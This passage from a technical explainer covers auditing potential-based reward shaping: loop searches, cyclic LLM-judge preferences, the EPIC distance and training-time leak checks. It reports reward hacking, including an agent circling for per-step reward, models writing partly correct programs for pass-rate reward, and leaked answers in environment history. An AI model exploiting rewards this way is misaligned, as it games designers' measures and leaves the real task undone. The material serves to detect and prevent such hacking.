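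One can search for such loops by training an agent on the shaping reward alone. If the terms cancel and the final score is zero, every policy has the same expected return, −Φ̄(s_0). If the average return climbs above this level, the agent has found a way to collect shaping reward that does not cancel.

Search results need retesting with new scores. If a program tries 100 ten-step loops once each with σ = 0.1 and no gap, the highest undiscounted total will be about 1.12 by chance.

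*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a similar search on reward models used to train language models. It trains one model to find weaknesses in a fixed reward model and another to detect answers that exploit them. The detector then limits the reward for suspicious answers during training. Shaping is easier to audit because the correct total is known in advance, whereas no formula gives the correct reward for a written answer.

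### Cycles in a judge's preferences

Loops deserve particular attention when a judge compares states instead of scoring them one at a time, because its preferences can form a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions and found that GPT-4o's preferences failed to form a consistent order in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%. If an agent earned a reward of 0.1 for each move to a state the judge preferred, it would earn 0.3 per lap of a three-state cycle, or a discounted total of 10 if it kept going forever.

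Ties cause many contradictions too, as when a judge rates A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C. In their TrustJudge experiments, with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, Wang and colleagues reduced the share of small groups of answers containing either kind of contradiction from 15.22% to 4.40%. Some loops that an agent could exploit remain, but fitting one potential to all the comparisons, as Müller and Kudenko do, removes them. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proves that, under two assumptions, preferences split uniquely into a part that follows a ranking and a cyclic part. Only the ranking part could serve as a potential.

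A judge can be repeatable and still have cycles. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small open models compare people waiting for housing support or emergency care. On all four datasets, Llama-3-8B had the fewest cycles, but Qwen2.5-7B produced the most repeatable rankings. Each run used a different random selection of comparisons, so their measure of repeatability isn't a pure retest.

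Checking that a state gets the same score twice doesn't show whether the shaping terms cancel around a loop. If each episode uses one random seed, a state's score can change between episodes, but the terms still cancel around every loop within an episode. When two deterministic prompts give scores that differ by a fixed amount, each prompt's scores are repeatable, but the terms don't cancel around any loop.

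### Removing potentials from a reward

Instead of testing particular routes, a designer can transform the whole reward so that any potential drops out. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a method called EPIC, which replaces a reward R with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. If R contains −Φ(s), the term −R(s, A, S′) adds Φ(s) back. The other terms remove γΦ(s′) and the remaining averages in the same way.

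EPIC then measures the correlation, ρ, between two transformed rewards and defines their distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance between the task reward and the shaped reward should be zero if the shaping is a true potential difference. With fresh scores, the rewards must first be averaged over many calls.

EPIC can't detect a gap δ that is equal in every state, because its transformation turns a constant reward c into c + γc − c − γc = 0. It does detect gaps that differ between states. Gleave and colleagues assume tasks that never end, where a constant gap is harmless. But in the locked room, a constant gap could lead the agent never to finish, even though the EPIC distance would be zero.

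EPIC also evaluates the reward on impossible moves, such as jumping from the start to an open door. This is fine if the model scores each state separately, but its answer may be unreliable if the prompt describes the whole move. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises this problem and proposes an alternative, DARD. Jenner and colleagues object that DARD still uses some unrealistic moves and can change which potential-equivalent group a reward belongs to. Their version uses only possible moves and splits each reward into a potential difference and a remainder that contains no potential difference. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) extends this work to data that includes few of the possible moves.

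A small but non-zero distance is hard to interpret. Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much return an agent can lose by optimising one reward instead of the other. With γ = 0.99, that limit is at least 1,600 times the distance times the typical size of the reward, so a distance of 0.01 guarantees very little. *STARC* (2023) proves that no metric of EPIC's type is sound, which means roughly that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the range of possible returns. The episode account is a simpler check for cancellation, and it detects a uniform gap.

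### Warning signs during training

If the shaping terms cancel, the shaped return minus the task return equals −Φ(s_0) in every episode, so a graph of this difference should be flat for a fixed start state. With fresh scores, the difference varies widely between episodes, but its average over 100 long episodes has a standard error of only about 0.1.

A gap makes the difference grow as episodes get longer. With δ = 0.02, the agent gains 0.04 from shaping in an episode of three moves, 0.34 in one of 20 and 1.25 in one of 100. It is therefore strong evidence of a leak if episode length and the difference rise together. Longer episodes alone are weak evidence, since an agent that stops falling into lava also has longer episodes.

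Rewards that don't cancel can produce the same pattern. When COBALT's developers rewarded each program directly for its test pass rate, models learned to keep writing partly correct programs. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a model-written reward gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward in a key-and-door puzzle. The agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time.

That paper uses an automatic rule that flags such rewards when the average shaped reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. The rule gave false alarms, and removing it raised success on the KeyCorridor task from 71% to 100% in a test with three runs per setting. Raising the reward threshold from 0.3 to 1.0 improved average results on another task but worsened them on KeyCorridor, though with so few runs, both changes are uncertain. Potential-based shaping doesn't need a tuned threshold, because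 −Φ(s_0) provides an exact reference.

### Automatic checks

Bahrpeyma calls for tools that automatically check whether generated rewards are potential-based, whether their final scores are correct, and whether an agent can gain reward by looping. He also recommends testing with deliberately misleading guidance and comparing shaped return with the original task criterion throughout training.

Existing tools cover parts of this. Gleave and colleagues published code for EPIC. The software in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* runs each generated reward on dummy inputs and asks the language model to fix any errors. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checks for robot policies, describes a system that tests whether model-written checking code runs, but not whether it matches the task. Eureka does more because it ranks generated rewards by how well the resulting agents perform the real task, but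 it might miss a shaping leak that the agent doesn't discover during the trial run. None of these tools adds up the shaping rewards and compares them with the scores at the two ends.

Checks before training may not be enough. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an audit of the training environments before the run, continued inspection of the agents' attempts throughout it, and 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Some environments had leaked answers, for example by leaving the correct solution in a project's version history. An episode account could also run throughout training, without extra model calls, and stop the run when a remainder that should be zero is not.
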